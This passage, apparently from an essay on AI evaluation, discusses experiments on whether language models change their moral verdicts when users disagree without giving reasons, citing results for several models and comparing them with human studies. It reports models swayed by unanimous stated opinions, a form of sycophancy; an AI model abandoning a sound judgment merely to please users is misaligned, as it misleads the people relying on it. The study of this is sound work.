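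A model may sometimes be right to change its judgment when a user disagrees without giving a reason. If a thoughtful person disagrees with you on a close call, that is some evidence that you have missed something, and it may be enough to change your answer. It should seldom be enough on a clear case. By this standard, the worst result for the models is that unanimous accounts supplied about half of the effect in the three models most influenced by stated opinions. It is also too early to praise GPT-6 Astra for its two changes in 24,000. None of the users in that experiment gave a reason, so we can't tell whether the model would change its judgment if given a good one.

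People should take the same test. They might not do well, since Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation with sensible reasons had little more influence than one with no reasons. A model could easily change its moral verdicts more often than people do and still be better at changing them for good reasons.
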